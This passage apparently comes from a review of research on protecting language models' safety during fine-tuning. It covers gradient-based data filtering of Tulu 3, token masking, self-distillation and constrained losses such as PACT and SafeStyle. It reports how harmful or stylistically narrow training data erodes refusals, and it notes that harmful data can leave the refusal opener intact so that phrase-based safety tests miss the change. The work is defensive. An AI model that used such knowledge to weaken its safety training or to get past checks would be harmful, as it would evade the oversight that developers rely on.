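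With more varied data, the advantage of matching nearly disappears because the original safety examples already have varied styles. After training on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose by 41.6 points without protection. It fell by 3.7 points with the original safety examples and by 4.5 with SafeStyle's rewritten ones.

### Removing or rewriting training examples

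Developers can also remove the data that weakens safety. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compared the gradient of each training example with the gradients of unsafe answers. They scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, an instruction dataset, in about an hour on eight high-end GPUs, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. This lowered the success rate of a standard automated attack by up to 22% across Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, while mostly preserving other abilities.

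The removed data included failed tool calls, arithmetic word problems, and direct answers to coding tasks. Direct answers fit Qi and colleagues' explanation because they skip the usual opener. However, the method uses gradients from whole examples and outperformed an earlier filter that used only the first ten tokens of each answer. This is only weak evidence that later tokens matter, because the two filters also differ in other ways.

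These results seem to conflict with those of Guo and colleagues, who found that the choice of harmless examples made little difference. But Guo's group trained on 100 examples and measured whether refusals collapsed, while Reddy and colleagues trained on most of a large dataset and measured resistance to an attack. A small random sample may be enough to disrupt the opener, while the most harmful examples still add to the damage in a long training run.

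Masking can apply the same kind of selection to tokens within an example. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) gives each answer token a safety-risk score, ranks the tokens across the whole dataset, as Token Cleaning does, and masks the riskiest share.

An older method rewords the training examples. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), the aligned model rewrites each training answer in its own words and then trains on the new version. If the rewritten answer begins with the model's usual opener, training doesn't need to make a large early correction. This method is unsuitable when the training is meant to teach a new style, such as returning only a database query.

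### Position, vocabulary or data

No study here compares all three kinds of protection at their best. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared PACT with the constrained loss, and Xiao and colleagues compared SafeStyle with the constrained loss, but neither group compared PACT with SafeStyle. Each new method outperformed the constrained loss in its own paper, under conditions that suited the new method. PACT's main tests use partly harmful data, and SafeStyle's use harmless data with a strong style.

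When the fine-tuning data is harmless, a warmup and a small number of safety examples seem best to start with. They take little extra compute and still let the model learn a new way to begin its answers. If most of the data shares a style, the safety examples should match it.

This approach depends on trusting the data. Wang, Shi and colleagues added 500 ordinary safety examples to a training set that already contained 500 harmful ones, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still gave harmful answers to 84.5% of HarmBench requests. PACT reduced the rate to 1.0%. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data therefore has a stronger reason to constrain the loss. In these tests, a protected vocabulary worked better than protected positions. But a list of English refusal words may not protect refusals in other languages, so the company would probably need to build the list from questions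 in every language it supports.

Harmful training data can also leave the opening words of an answer intact and change only what follows, so protecting the first tokens is not enough. A safety test that only searches for refusal phrases would miss this change, so developers need to check the whole answer after fine-tuning.
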